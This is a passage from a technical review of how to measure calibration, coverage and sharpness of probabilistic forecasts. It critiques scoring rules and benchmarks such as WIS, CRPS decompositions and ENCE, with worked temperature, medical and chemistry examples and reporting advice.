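| Standard deviation halved | 1.64 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Standard deviation doubled | 6.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean too high by 1 | 3.29 | 3.13 | 0.03 |

Even the correct forecast has a penalty of 0.84, a fifth of its score, so the penalties don't measure miscalibration alone. An evaluator needs to know this baseline to judge whether a penalty is too large.

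Perfect coverage for a 90% interval is 90% on any dataset, but the best possible interval score depends on how noisy the outcomes are, which is usually unknown. In the two-group example, the best possible score is 4.13 for easy cases and 12.38 for hard ones. A score of 8.25 is therefore hard to interpret without another model's score on the same data. The noisiest cases also contribute most to the average.

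The weighted interval score (WIS) extends the split to several levels. For a forecast with median m and K central intervals,

WIS = (½ × |y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) × IS_k) / (K + ½)

where IS_k is the interval score at level 1 − α_k. The weight α_k/2 cancels the factor 2/α_k, so each miss costs exactly its distance. With many evenly spaced levels, WIS approaches CRPS. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected a median and 11 intervals from each team, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11 levels. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater, calls WIS the "de facto standard" in epidemiology.

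Suppose the forecast is 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 24 °C. With only the 50% and 90% intervals, WIS is about 2.5 °C, of which 0.4 comes from the widths and 2.1 from underprediction.

Bracher and colleagues applied the split to two models that forecast flu activity a week ahead during the 2016/17 season. The models' intervals had similar widths. One model's 80% intervals contained every outcome, and the other's contained 88%. The second model was better on coverage alone, since 88% is closer to 80%, but its misses incurred larger penalties and its WIS was worse, at 0.35 percentage points against 0.25 for the first.

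### Splitting CRPS into three parts

Another approach separates miscalibration from a lack of information. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) describes the general method.

1. Recalibrate the forecasts, and compute the mean CRPS of the result.
2. Miscalibration is the original mean CRPS minus the recalibrated one.
3. Uncertainty is the mean CRPS of a forecaster who always issues the overall distribution of the outcomes.
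4. Discrimination is uncertainty minus the recalibrated CRPS. It measures how well the forecasts tell cases apart.

The parts then add up:

CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

In the simulation where a state μ sets the mean of each outcome, the uncertainty part is 0.80 for every forecaster. The table gives the other parts with unlimited data.

| What the forecaster does | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
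|---|---|---|---|
| Sees μ exactly | 0.56 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Sees μ with noise but treats it as exact | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Ignores μ | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Recalibrating could improve the second forecaster's score by 0.05, but any further improvement would require better information about μ. Neither coverage nor width gives this comparison directly.

The first step, recalibration, is difficult with real data. Ideally, it would produce auto-calibrated forecasts by replacing each forecast with the distribution of outcomes that follow it. But when every forecast is different, only one outcome follows each, so the recalibrated forecast is that outcome. Its CRPS is zero, and the whole original score counts as miscalibration.

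Arnold and colleagues solve this with isotonic distributional regression. It fits the distributions with the lowest CRPS, under the constraint that a higher forecast must lead to a recalibrated distribution that is at least as high. They compared the miscalibration that several methods give for an ensemble forecast of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport with a mean CRPS of 0.75.

| Method | Miscalibration |
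|---|---|
| Hersbach's method for ensembles | 0.08 |
| Separate recalibration at each threshold | 0.16 |
| Separate recalibration at each quantile level | 0.18 |
| Isotonic distributional regression | 0.34 |
| Grouping identical forecasts | 0.75 |

Miscalibration could therefore account for a tenth of this score or almost half of it, depending on the method. The isotonic version never gives a lower miscalibration than either of the two separate recalibrations. Its miscalibration and discrimination terms are also never negative, whereas Hersbach's method can produce negative discrimination.

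The isotonic condition also affects the result, because isotonic recalibration cannot reverse the order of the forecasts. The forecaster who sees μ but reverses its sign has a CRPS of 1.39. Full recalibration would undo the reversal, giving a miscalibration of 0.83 and a discrimination of 0.23, while isotonic recalibration gives 0.59 and zero. Gaussian forecasts with different standard deviations are another difficulty. Their cumulative curves cross, so neither forecast counts as higher. Arnold and colleagues handle this by ignoring the far tails, where many crossings occur, as long as the mean CRPS barely changes.

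Sampling noise also affects the split. The isotonic fit uses the same outcomes it is scored on, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show some miscalibration on a finite test set, just as it will usually have an ECE above zero.

### Can a worse-calibrated model win?

Chung and colleagues object to relying on pinball loss. They prove that if a model has zero ECE on a finite dataset, there is always another model with lower pinball loss at every level but higher ECE on the same data. Their proof builds the second model one quantile at a time, as the following example shows for the 90% quantile with 100 days of temperatures.

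1. The original model is calibrated, so 90 outcomes are at or below their predicted quantiles.
2. Choose a day when the outcome was above. Say the quantile was 22 °C and the temperature 24 °C, a loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
3. Raise that day's quantile to 33 °C. The outcome is now 9 °C below it, so the loss is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, half of what it was.
4. Now 91 outcomes are at or below their quantiles, and the calibration gap has grown from 0 to 0.01.

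Constructing the rival requires knowing the outcome in advance. If 22 °C was the true quantile of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 °C, raising it to 33 °C would increase the expected loss on a new outcome from 0.35 to 1.36. In the extreme case, a model that memorized every temperature and output it as every quantile would have zero pinball loss and zero squared error, but an ECE of 0.5, the maximum. The proposition therefore describes overfitting to the scored outcomes, which is consistent with pinball loss being proper.

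Their experiment is harder to dismiss because it used held-out data. They trained a network on the Boston housing dataset, replaced the real prices with the network's predictions, and added uniform noise of a known width. They then trained a second network to minimize pinball loss at all quantile levels. On the test set, its loss kept falling while its calibration got worse. At the epoch with the best validation loss, its forecasts were sharper than the true noise and badly miscalibrated.

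A proper score can rank a miscalibrated forecaster above a calibrated one when the competing models are all imperfect, however much new data is used. In the simulation above, the forecaster who ignores μ is calibrated and has an expected 90% interval score of 5.83. The one who treats a noisy μ as exact has only 82% coverage but a better score of 5.32, because the information in the noisy μ improves the score more than overconfidence worsens it. A miscalibrated forecaster can still improve its score by correcting the miscalibration, and here allowing for the noise would bring the score to 4.76.

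*Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) gives a similar explanation for trained models. A proper loss is the sum of a calibration term and a term that measures how informative the forecasts are. A model that cannot fully minimize the loss may end up with a compromise between the two. Chung and colleagues consider this compromise arbitrary, and argue that it favors sharpness too much in very flexible models.

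Ordinary regularization did not reliably fix the problem. Chung and colleagues tried dropout and two penalties on the network's weights, at many strengths. Even the best-calibrated version improved ECE on only three of eight public datasets. They suggest that regularization also smooths the predictions across quantile levels, which pushes the quantiles closer together. They propose instead a training loss with separate terms for calibration and sharpness and an adjustable weight between them. This makes the compromise explicit, but someone has to choose the weight, and a loss based on calibration alone could lead the model to ignore its inputs.

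Recalibrating after training avoids that choice. Kuleshov and Deshpande prove that, with enough data, their recalibration method gives calibrated forecasts without worsening the proper score, although they will probably be less sharp. Chung and colleagues tested the simpler isotonic method on a network trained with the interval score. ECE fell on all eight datasets, and pinball loss fell on six and stayed the same on two. Calibration within random subgroups hardly improved, except on one dataset.

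## What have experiments comparing the measures found?

Chung and colleagues judged isotonic recalibration by ECE and pinball loss, and neither measure got worse on any dataset. The same procedure can look harmful by other measures. Wibbeke and colleagues examined how often this happens by applying 13 measures to the same forecasts. The measures included ENCE, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), CRPS and negative log-likelihood (NLL).

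The forecasts came from deep ensembles, each combining five small neural networks trained on different resamples of the data. The experiments used 16 real datasets, with 164 to 34,941 cases each, and 10 synthetic ones, with 1,000 noise-free cases each. The ensembles were trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the other 30%.

### Ranking the datasets

For each measure, Wibbeke and colleagues ranked the datasets from best to worst score, then computed rank correlations between the rankings. They reasoned that a good model should score well on every measure. On the real data, the measures formed two groups:

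- RMSE, sharpness, NLL, CRPS, the interval score and pinball loss
- the calibration score, ECPE, QCE and, less closely, ENCE.

Coverage, CWC and UCE fitted neither group. Some correlations between the groups were moderately negative, so datasets that scored well on one group tended to score badly on the other. The same groups appeared on the synthetic data, but most of the negative correlations disappeared. The exception was ENCE, which had weak to moderate negative correlations with most other measures.

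This is weak evidence that the measures conflict. Most measures in the first group are in the units of the outcome, and the paper describes rescaling the inputs but not the outcomes. Recording a dataset's outcomes in grams instead of kilograms would multiply its CRPS by 1,000 and leave its ENCE unchanged. The group also includes RMSE, which doesn't use the stated uncertainty, and sharpness, which doesn't use the outcomes. Their agreement with CRPS suggests that these rankings mostly reflect the size of the errors. Units can't explain everything, though, because UCE is in squared units and only partly agreed with this group.

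Standardizing the outcomes would not fully solve the problem, because even the best possible proper score depends on how noisy the outcomes are. Proper scores are meant for comparing forecasts of the same outcomes, but here they were used to rank forecasts of different outcomes.

### Before and after recalibration

The next experiment did compare forecasts of the same outcomes. Wibbeke and colleagues recalibrated the real-data ensembles in four ways: isotonic regression, variance scaling, and two methods based on Gaussian processes (GP-Normal and GP-Beta). They counted a measure as improved or worsened only if it changed by more than 3%.

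For nearly every dataset and method, recalibration improved at least one measure and worsened another. The proper scores often changed by less than 3%, and the calibration measures changed more, in both directions. A researcher could make almost any of these recalibrations look successful by choosing the measure after seeing the results. The experiment could not show which measures were right, because nobody knows the true uncertainty in real data.

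### Four planted faults

Wibbeke and colleagues simulated forecasts so that the uncertainty would be known. For each real outcome y, they chose a standard deviation σ and drew the prediction from a Gaussian centred on y. They then introduced four faults, which should all have made the scores worse.

| Planted fault | What happened to the scores |
|---|---|
| Standard deviations multiplied by 0.9 | Most calibration measures got worse, while proper scores generally changed by less than 3% |
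| Standard deviations multiplied by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 | Some calibration measures improved, but ENCE usually got worse |
| Predictions multiplied by 0.9 | NLL got worse, while other proper scores often improved |
| Predictions multiplied by 0.9 to 1.1, and standard deviations by 1.1 to 0.9 | NLL, ENCE, CWC and UCE usually got worse, while other calibration measures improved on about half the datasets |

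Wibbeke and colleagues repeated the fourth test 100 times. CWC was the most stable measure, and ENCE was slightly more reliable than UCE. They still recommend ENCE overall, because CWC depends on a penalty setting and checks only one nominal level.

### The 3% threshold

A percentage threshold favours measures that start close to zero. The next table shows the first fault for Gaussian errors with a true standard deviation of 1. It assumes 1,000 cases, ten equal-size bins for ENCE, and 95% intervals for CWC and the interval score.

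| Measure | Correct forecast | Standard deviation 10% too small | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.566 | +0.3% |
| NLL | 1.419 | 1.431 | +0.8% |
| Interval score | 4.68 | 4.78 | +2.2% |
| ENCE | 0.056 | 0.117 | about +110% |
| CWC, as a multiple of the correct width | 1.7 | 4.8 | about +190% |
| Miscalibration area | 0.010 | 0.034 | about +240% |

All six scores get worse, but the three proper scores stay below the threshold. Most of a proper score comes from the unavoidable spread of the outcomes, so even a clear calibration fault changes it by only a small percentage. For NLL, the percentage also depends on the units. The fault adds 0.012 whatever the units, which is 12% of a score of 0.1 but 0.24% of a score of 5.

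A fairer test would compare each change with its sampling noise. If both forecasts are scored on the same 1,000 outcomes, the differences in CRPS and NLL are each a little over two standard errors, while the shift in average coverage is nearly four. The calibration measures would still do better, but by much less.

The threshold also explains some of the false improvements. Multiplying the standard deviations by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 adds only about 0.0005 to the miscalibration area, because the errors almost cancel in the pooled coverage. The null value for 1,000 cases is 0.010, so a 3% change in either direction is only 0.0003, and whether the score rises or falls depends on chance.

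### Were the original forecasts perfect?

Wibbeke and colleagues call the original simulated forecasts perfectly calibrated. The forecast errors do have the stated size, so the PIT values are uniform. But drawing predictions around the true outcomes does not make the forecasts the best possible.

Suppose the outcomes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each prediction is the outcome plus an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 1. When the prediction is 2, the outcomes average only 1, because a prediction that high usually includes a positive error. The best forecast then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, but the simulated forecast has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulated forecasts are therefore not auto-calibrated.

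Multiplying every prediction by 0.9 moves it closer to the best one, making the forecasts more accurate but less well calibrated. The mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.82 and CRPS from 0.564 to 0.512. With unlimited data, ENCE rises from 0 to 0.09 because the stated standard deviation is now too large for the smaller errors.

In general, multiplying the predictions by 0.9 reduces the mean squared error if the root mean square of σ is more than 23% of the root mean square of the outcomes. This could easily happen in the benchmark. The formula for σ is

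σ = 0.05R + sin²(2πy/R) + a Gaussian random amount with standard deviation 0.05R,

where R is the range of the outcomes. The sine term does not grow with R. For outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ therefore averages more than half the range, and the planted "fault" makes the predictions more accurate. The proper scores that improved may have been right.

The formula causes another problem when R is large. The random amount then makes σ negative in about 15% of cases, and the benchmark replaces these values with a tiny constant. The predictions in these cases almost equal the outcomes, so changing them by a few percent creates errors enormous compared with the stated uncertainty. If the constant were 0.001, for example, an error of 5 would add 12.5 million to the NLL of that case. With ten equal-size bins, the lowest bin would contain only such cases, and ENCE would also become very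 large. This may be why NLL was the only proper score to react reliably to changed predictions, and it may explain part of ENCE's success.

CWC also had an advantage, because none of the four faults made the standard deviations uniformly too large. In the example with 1,000 cases, overstating the standard deviations by 10% would improve the average CWC from 1.7 to 1.1 times the correct width, because wider intervals make a calibrated model less likely to be penalized for falling just short of 95% coverage by chance. CWC also gives a perfect score to intervals of zero width. Given both flaws, its strong result in the benchmark is a poor reason to use it.

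### Sample size and bins

Wibbeke and colleagues recommend at least 500 to 1,000 cases and about 100 per bin, though they call the second figure "just an educated guess". That guess is consistent with the ENCE of a perfectly calibrated model, which is about 0.056 with 100 Gaussian errors per bin and 0.080 with 50. Many of their own test sets were too small by this standard. After the 70/30 split, 7 of the 16 real datasets and all ten synthetic ones had fewer than 500 test cases. The smallest test set had about 49, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ENCE of roughly 0.25 with ten bins.

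They also prefer ENCE for having no settings to choose, but the number of bins has to be chosen. They used 10, and the measures behaved much the same with 7 and 15. The scores would still change, since a perfect model's ENCE is 46% higher with 15 bins than with 7. The benchmark code is public, so other researchers could rerun it with standardized outcomes and a σ that scales with the outcomes.

### A case for calibration error

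An earlier comparison, *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), reached a different recommendation. It compared four measures: calibration error (its name for the calibration score of Kuleshov and colleagues), NLL, Spearman's rank correlation between stated uncertainty and absolute error, and the area under the sparsification error (AUSE). The last two measure how well the stated uncertainties rank the errors.

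1. Remove the cases with the largest stated uncertainty first, and track the mean absolute error of the rest.
2. Repeat this, removing the cases with the largest actual errors first.
3. Divide both curves by the overall mean absolute error, and take the area between them.

An AUSE of zero means that stated uncertainty identifies the largest errors as well as the errors themselves would.

The experiments tested two models on 1,000 cases from each of four synthetic datasets, for which the true distribution is known. In one dataset, the outcome is 0.5 plus or minus cos(2πx), with a little noise, so for most inputs it falls near one of two separate values. A deep ensemble with Gaussian forecasts predicted the midpoint. An energy-based model, which can learn distributions of any shape, found both values.

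| Forecast | AUSE | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.0229 | 0.81 |
| Energy-based model | 0.582 | 0.0018 | −0.65 |
| True distribution | 0.518 | 0.0001 | −0.79 |

The ensemble has an almost perfect AUSE even though it puts much of its probability where outcomes rarely fall. The distance from the midpoint to either value depends only on x, so the ensemble can predict the size of its error very well. AUSE is useful to someone who wants to discard the worst predictions, but here it ranks a poor distribution above the true one.

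Ranking measures are also of little use when the noise is constant. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) considers them inapplicable in that case because there is no order to recover. On the constant-noise dataset, the true distribution and the ensemble both had an AUSE of 0.59.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues tested the measures' stability by varying the size of the test set from 8 to 65,536 cases. Calibration error stabilized fastest, and all four measures were stable beyond about 1,000 cases. They recommend calibration error for its stability and its clear lower bound of zero, but note that it does not show how wrong the predictions can be.

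Some of this stability comes from squaring the gaps. If the squared gaps are averaged over levels, the null value is only 0.00017 for 1,000 cases, which fits the true distributions' scores of 0.0001 to 0.0003. With 64 cases, the null value would be 0.0026, more than the ensemble's score of 0.0023 on the constant-noise data, though the paper finds no meaningful bias in any measure with more than 64 cases.

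They advise against Spearman's correlation because it was close to zero on every dataset, but the reported values look wrong. In the example with two separate values, the ensemble's AUSE of 0.007 means its uncertainties rank the errors almost correctly, so the correlation should be near 1, but the paper reports −0.04. On another dataset, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 × |cos(1.5πx)|, the true distribution should have a correlation of about 0.5, but the paper reports 0.03. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the calculation. Wibbeke and colleagues later left rank correlation out of their benchmark because of this study.

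Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues also tested a network that compares the two images from a stereo camera and estimates how far each point shifts between them. As they added noise to the images, the average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, but the calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.17, so choosing the working conditions by calibration error would mean choosing the noisiest images. AUSE also fell, from 0.16 to 0.10. Of the uncertainty measures, only NLL got worse. They note that the network's training method tends to produce forecasts that are not sharp, so the larger errors may have fitted its wide predicted distributions better.

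### Estimating blood pressure

*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* compares methods for estimating uncertainty rather than the measures themselves, but its results show how much the choice of measure matters. Two networks, a large ResNet and a simpler AlexNet, estimated blood pressure from ten seconds of an optical pulse signal (a photoplethysmogram). The study applied seven uncertainty techniques to them, some in combination.

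In the first test, the 51,720 signals came from 1,293 surgical patients who also appeared in the training data. For systolic pressure, each of three measures had a different winner.

| Network and method | CRPS (mmHg) | Coverage of 68% intervals | ENCE | Mean absolute error (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Monte Carlo dropout | 5.99 | 74% | 0.062 | 8.38 |
| ResNet, conformal prediction | 6.62 | 68% | 0.073 | 9.28 |
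| AlexNet, quantile regression with isotonic recalibration | 7.44 | 70% | 0.016 | 10.49 |

The method with the best ENCE had a mean absolute error 25% larger than the method with the best CRPS. A less accurate model can score better on ENCE if it correctly predicts the size of its larger errors. The study selected its most reliable models by their average ENCE for systolic and diastolic pressure, and the less accurate method ranked first. The study generally advises weighing reliability against accuracy, but this selection did not consider accuracy. Harris and colleagues, in a guide from the same research project, likewise conclude that the best technique depends on the measure.

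The second test used 144 patients who were not in the training data. Recalibrating the ResNet ensemble by scaling its variances made it overconfident. Its ENCE for systolic pressure rose from 0.041 to 0.107, and the coverage of its 68% intervals fell from 68% to 63%. The scaling factor came from 45 other patients, who may have differed from those in the test. CRPS rose only from 8.71 to 8.72 mmHg; it also barely changed in the calculation with standard deviations 10% too small. The difference is minor for someone choosing between networks, but a clinician who relies on the intervals would need to know that they are too narrow.

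### Comparisons in chemistry

Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, compared rank correlation, miscalibration area and NLL with the reliability diagram behind ENCE. They used nine random forests that predict logP, a measure of how a molecule divides between oil and water. The training sets had 100 to 150,000 molecules, and the test set had 5,000.

Seven of the nine models had a miscalibration area of 0.01 or less, which is nearly perfect. But their reliability diagrams had slopes of only 0.55 to 0.69, against an ideal of 1. Small stated uncertainties were too small and large ones were too large, and these errors cancelled in the miscalibration area because it pools all predictions.

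NLL fell steadily from 1.73 to 1.11 as the training set grew, mainly because the predictions became more accurate. To separate accuracy from calibration, Rasmussen and colleagues simulated errors from each model's stated uncertainties 1,000 times and computed the NLL expected if those uncertainties were correct. For the smallest training set, this expected NLL was 1.46 but the observed NLL was 1.73, which shows that the stated uncertainties were too small.

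The reference is less informative than it seems. Both values of NLL use the same stated standard deviations, so for Gaussian forecasts the difference between them is

½ × (mean squared standardized error − 1).

Comparing a model's NLL with a reference value checks only average calibration. In a task predicting the ionization energies of metal complexes, one model had a slope of 0.27 because its largest uncertainties were far too large. Its NLL was 0.90, close to the reference of 0.89, so the comparison did not reveal the fault.

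A simulated reference is more useful for rank correlation, which has no fixed target. Even when the uncertainties are correct, a single error can be small where the uncertainty is large. In one simulation with standard deviations from 0.5 to 1.5, correct uncertainties gave a correlation of 0.31. The random forests had correlations of 0.10 to 0.14, which would have been 0.18 to 0.21 if their stated uncertainties were correct.

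The cleanest comparison used two sets of uncertainties for the same predictions, so differences in accuracy could not affect the result. Both sets came from a neural network that predicts logP and depended on how far each molecule was from similar training molecules, with the distance measured at a different layer of the network for each set.

| Layer used | Slope (ideal 1) | NLL | Rank correlation |
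|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 1.20 | −0.50 | 0.17 |
| Molecular representation | 1.85 | −0.46 | 0.23 |

The first set has the better slope and NLL, but the second ranks the errors better. A more flexible conversion from distance to uncertainty improved the second set's NLL to −0.48 without changing its rank correlation. Poor scaling was easier to correct here than poor ranking would have been.

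Rasmussen and colleagues prefer the reliability diagram because it reveals faults that pooling hides. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues prefer a pooled calibration error because it stabilizes quickly as the test set grows. These recommendations are compatible, since pooling more cases reduces noise but loses information about where the faults are. Wibbeke and colleagues instead tested which scores respond to a deliberately introduced change, and a score can respond strongly without ranking forecasts well.

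Rasmussen and colleagues point out that a chemist screening for a few promising molecules mainly needs the small uncertainties to be right, while one choosing which molecules to study next also needs to trust the large ones. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* found that no method did consistently well on all of the paper's four measures when predicting solubility and redox potential. Networks that output a mean and a variance had a good ENCE, but their uncertainties predicted errors poorly on unfamiliar kinds of molecules.

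## How can calibration, coverage and sharpness be reported together?

No single measure compared in the previous section suits every purpose, so an evaluator usually has to report several, which fit into one table. So that readers can check the table, the evaluator also has to give the formula for each number and show how much the number could vary by chance.

### What to include

1. State how many test cases there are and where they come from. Confirm that nobody used them for training, recalibration or choosing between models.
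2. Give the ECE with its exact formula and levels, next to its null value. For 400 independent cases the null value is about 0.016, and about one perfect model in twenty scores above 0.029.
3. Give coverage at several nominal levels, with a binomial confidence interval for each. If 360 of 400 outcomes fall inside their 90% intervals, the Wilson method gives a range from 87% to 93%.
4. Give the mean and median interval width in the units of the outcome. Next to them, give the width for a baseline that ignores the inputs, such as the past distribution of outcomes issued unchanged for every case.
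5. Give coverage within groups, formed both by interval width and by the inputs that matter most to the user. Choose the groups before looking at the results, and give the number of cases in each.
6. Give one proper score with its standard error. To compare two models, use the standard error of the difference between their scores on the same cases.

Reported metrics need formulas, because papers can define the same abbreviation differently. Harris and colleagues, in their guide to uncertainty for optical pulse signals, define PICP as coverage. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, the blood-pressure study, divides coverage by the nominal level, so its ideal PICP is 1. For 68% intervals, a PICP of 0.96 therefore means that 96% of outcomes fell inside them by the guide's definition, but only about 66% by the study's. Similarly, the coverage calibration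 error is a sum of squared gaps in the guide but an average in the study.

### Three models on 400 cases

The models in the following example are invented. The figures are averages, calculated from Gaussian formulas, over test sets of 400 independent temperature forecasts, 300 for coastal stations and 100 for inland ones. ECE is the quantile version with 99 levels.

- The baseline issues the long-run temperature distribution every time, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 6 °C.
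- Model A's predictions are not very accurate, but its uncertainty is right. Its errors have standard deviations of 2.5 °C on the coast and 5 °C inland, and it states exactly these values.
- Model B is more accurate, with errors of 1.5 °C and 3 °C, but the standard deviations it states are 25% too small.
- Model C makes the same predictions as model B. It attaches the pooled distribution of past errors to every prediction, so all its 90% intervals have the same width.

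| | Baseline | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (null value 0.016) | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 50% | 50% | 39% | 50% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 90% | 78% | 90% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 95% | 95% | 86% | 95% |
| Mean width of 90% intervals (°C) | 19.7 | 10.3 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Median width of 90% intervals (°C) | 19.7 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
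| Coverage of 90% intervals, coastal | 90% | 90% | 78% | 96% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, inland | 90% | 90% | 78% | 71% |
| 90% interval score (°C), with standard error | 24.8 ± 1.0 | 12.9 ± 0.6 | 8.6 ± 0.6 | 8.9 ± 0.5 |

For a calibrated model, the measured coverage of 90% intervals has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points over all cases, 1.7 over the coastal cases and 3.0 over the inland ones.

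Someone who saw only the ECE would reject model B but couldn't choose between the other two models. One of those is the baseline, which uses no information about tomorrow's weather.

Adding overall coverage and width makes model C the obvious choice. It has the right coverage at all three levels, and its intervals are 39% narrower than model A's.

The rows for coastal and inland stations change that conclusion. Model C's intervals miss 29% of inland outcomes, almost three times as many as they should, which puts coverage about six standard errors too low. Grouping by width could not have revealed this. Model B's intervals also miss too many outcomes, but equally often in both groups.

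The interval scores of models B and C differ by 0.31 °C, and the standard error of that difference is also 0.31 °C, so 400 cases are too few to show which model scores better. Model B's fault is easier to correct, though. Multiplying all of its standard deviations by 4/3 would bring its coverage to 90% in both groups, with a mean width of 6.2 °C and an interval score of 7.7 °C. No single factor can do this for model C, because its inland intervals need to be wider and its coastal ones narrower.

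The model with the worst ECE is therefore the best one to develop further. A user who needs trustworthy intervals now and has no data for recalibration should still choose model A. Whoever recalibrates model B should fit the factor on separate data and repeat the evaluation, because a factor fitted on the 400 test cases would make the model's coverage look better than it is.

### How much undercoverage is acceptable?

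Interval widths can still be compared when coverage is slightly too low, as the wind forecasts showed. With Gaussian errors, 90% intervals that contain 88% of outcomes need to be only 6% wider to reach 90% coverage. A model whose intervals are 20% narrower than a competitor's would still have the narrower intervals after this correction, but one whose intervals are 3% narrower would not.

When coverage falls further short of its target, it is safer to recalibrate every model on the same held-out data before comparing interval widths. In the table, model B's intervals are 27% narrower than model C's, but only 2% narrower once they have the right coverage.

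The size of the test set limits how strict a rule on minimum coverage can be. With 400 cases, a minimum of 87% is two standard errors below the nominal 90%. A minimum of 88% would need about 900 cases to leave the same margin in standard errors.

Whether a shortfall in coverage matters depends on the decision. Harris and colleagues describe a clinician who prescribes a drug when the whole 95% interval for a measurement is above a threshold. If the interval does have 95% coverage and misses are equally likely on either side, the chance that the true value is below the threshold is at most 2.5%. If coverage is actually 80%, that chance can be as high as 10%, so up to four times as many patients could receive the drug unnecessarily.

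### Which levels to report

The evaluator should fix in advance the level that the user will act on, since anyone who tries many levels will probably find one where coverage looks right. Checking a second level nearer the middle, such as 50%, helps show whether the distribution has the wrong shape.

Checking coverage at very high levels requires a large test set. With 400 cases, correct 99% intervals miss four outcomes on average, and they miss eight or more about 5% of the time. Intervals with only 98% coverage miss eight on average, but they would still miss seven or fewer on nearly half of such test sets.

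Reporting coverage at several nominal levels can reveal a fault that a single level would hide. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked language models 500 test questions that call for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at a nominal level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Each figure shows overconfidence, and together they show that asking for a higher confidence level hardly increased coverage.

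After conformal recalibration, the average interval score of the three main models fell by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level. The results tables give coverage and scores but not interval widths.

### Related cases

The standard errors above assume independent cases. In one of the blood-pressure tests in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, 57,600 signals came from only 144 patients, 400 each. Treating the signals as independent gives a standard error of 0.19 percentage points for the coverage of 68% intervals. But if a model's intervals are wrong for one signal, they are probably wrong for many others from the same patient.

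A standard correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per patient and ρ is the correlation between hits and misses within a patient. Even a modest ρ of 0.1 would reduce 57,600 signals to the equivalent of about 1,400 independent ones and raise the standard error to 1.2 points. An evaluator who does not know ρ can use a bootstrap that resamples whole patients instead of single signals. The null value of ECE needs the same treatment.

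In a time series, blocks of time can take the place of patients. Gneiting and colleagues computed the CRPS of their wind forecasts separately for each of seven months and treated the months as practically independent. The regime-switching method beat the autoregressive one in all seven. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of it winning every month would be 1 in 128.

They also checked whether PIT values were correlated over time. For the autoregressive method, the distance of the PIT value from one half was correlated for up to five hours. This fits the method's known weakness, that its intervals cannot adjust when predictability changes from hour to hour.

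### Test data that differ from later use

Good coverage on a test set is evidence only about similar cases. In the blood-pressure study, the 68% intervals that conformal prediction gave for the ResNet's systolic pressure predictions had 68% coverage on patients who were also in the training data, but only 59% on new patients. As with variance scaling, the calibration patients may have differed too much from the test patients, though the study does not rule out a problem in its implementation.

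The study compares each model with a simple baseline by dividing the model's mean absolute error by the error from always predicting the median of the training data. For systolic pressure, the best ratio rose from 0.56 on familiar patients to 0.83 on new ones, so the best model's error on new patients was only 17% lower than the baseline's. Anyone who plans to use such a model on new patients needs the new-patient results reported separately, because averaging the two sets would hide the difference.

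When only one test set is available, the evaluator can at least compare the test inputs with those expected in use and report coverage separately for the least familiar cases.

### Current guidance in medical sensing

Harris and colleagues cover much of the list above. They pair coverage with mean width and recommend checking calibration within groups, for example by signal-to-noise ratio, since uncertainty estimates may be less reliable when the signal is poor. They advise developers to decide first which form of uncertainty the user needs, such as an interval or a variance, then try a range of model settings and choose the best trade-off between accuracy and reliability within groups. They consider reliability for the individual patient the most relevant kind, but note that good measures of it are lacking.

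Their recommendations do not include null values or confidence intervals, although they warn that ENCE grows with the number of bins. They also write that reliable uncertainties give a CRPS close to zero, but noisy outcomes prevent this. For example, if blood pressure varied around the best possible prediction with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, a perfect Gaussian forecast would have a mean CRPS of 2.8 mmHg.

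The study behind the guide is fairly complete. Its tables give CRPS, coverage at two levels, the coverage calibration error, ENCE and the accuracy baseline, and it used a bootstrap to compare the methods with the best ENCE. But the tables omit interval widths, so a clinician cannot tell from them whether an interval is narrow enough to guide treatment.

### Numerical estimates by language models

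Language models usually give an interval at one confidence level instead of a full distribution, so most evaluations of their estimates report coverage rather than ECE. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the 2025 shortfall in silver supply. The models could search a fixed collection of older articles before giving a 90% interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%.

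The tables have no standard errors, but readers can estimate them by treating the questions as independent. At 1,000 questions, Gemini's shortfall of 11 points is more than ten times the standard error calculated by assuming correct coverage, so the overconfidence is clear. Its lead of 2.7 points over Grok 4 is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the order of the leading models is much less certain than the finding that all of them fell short.

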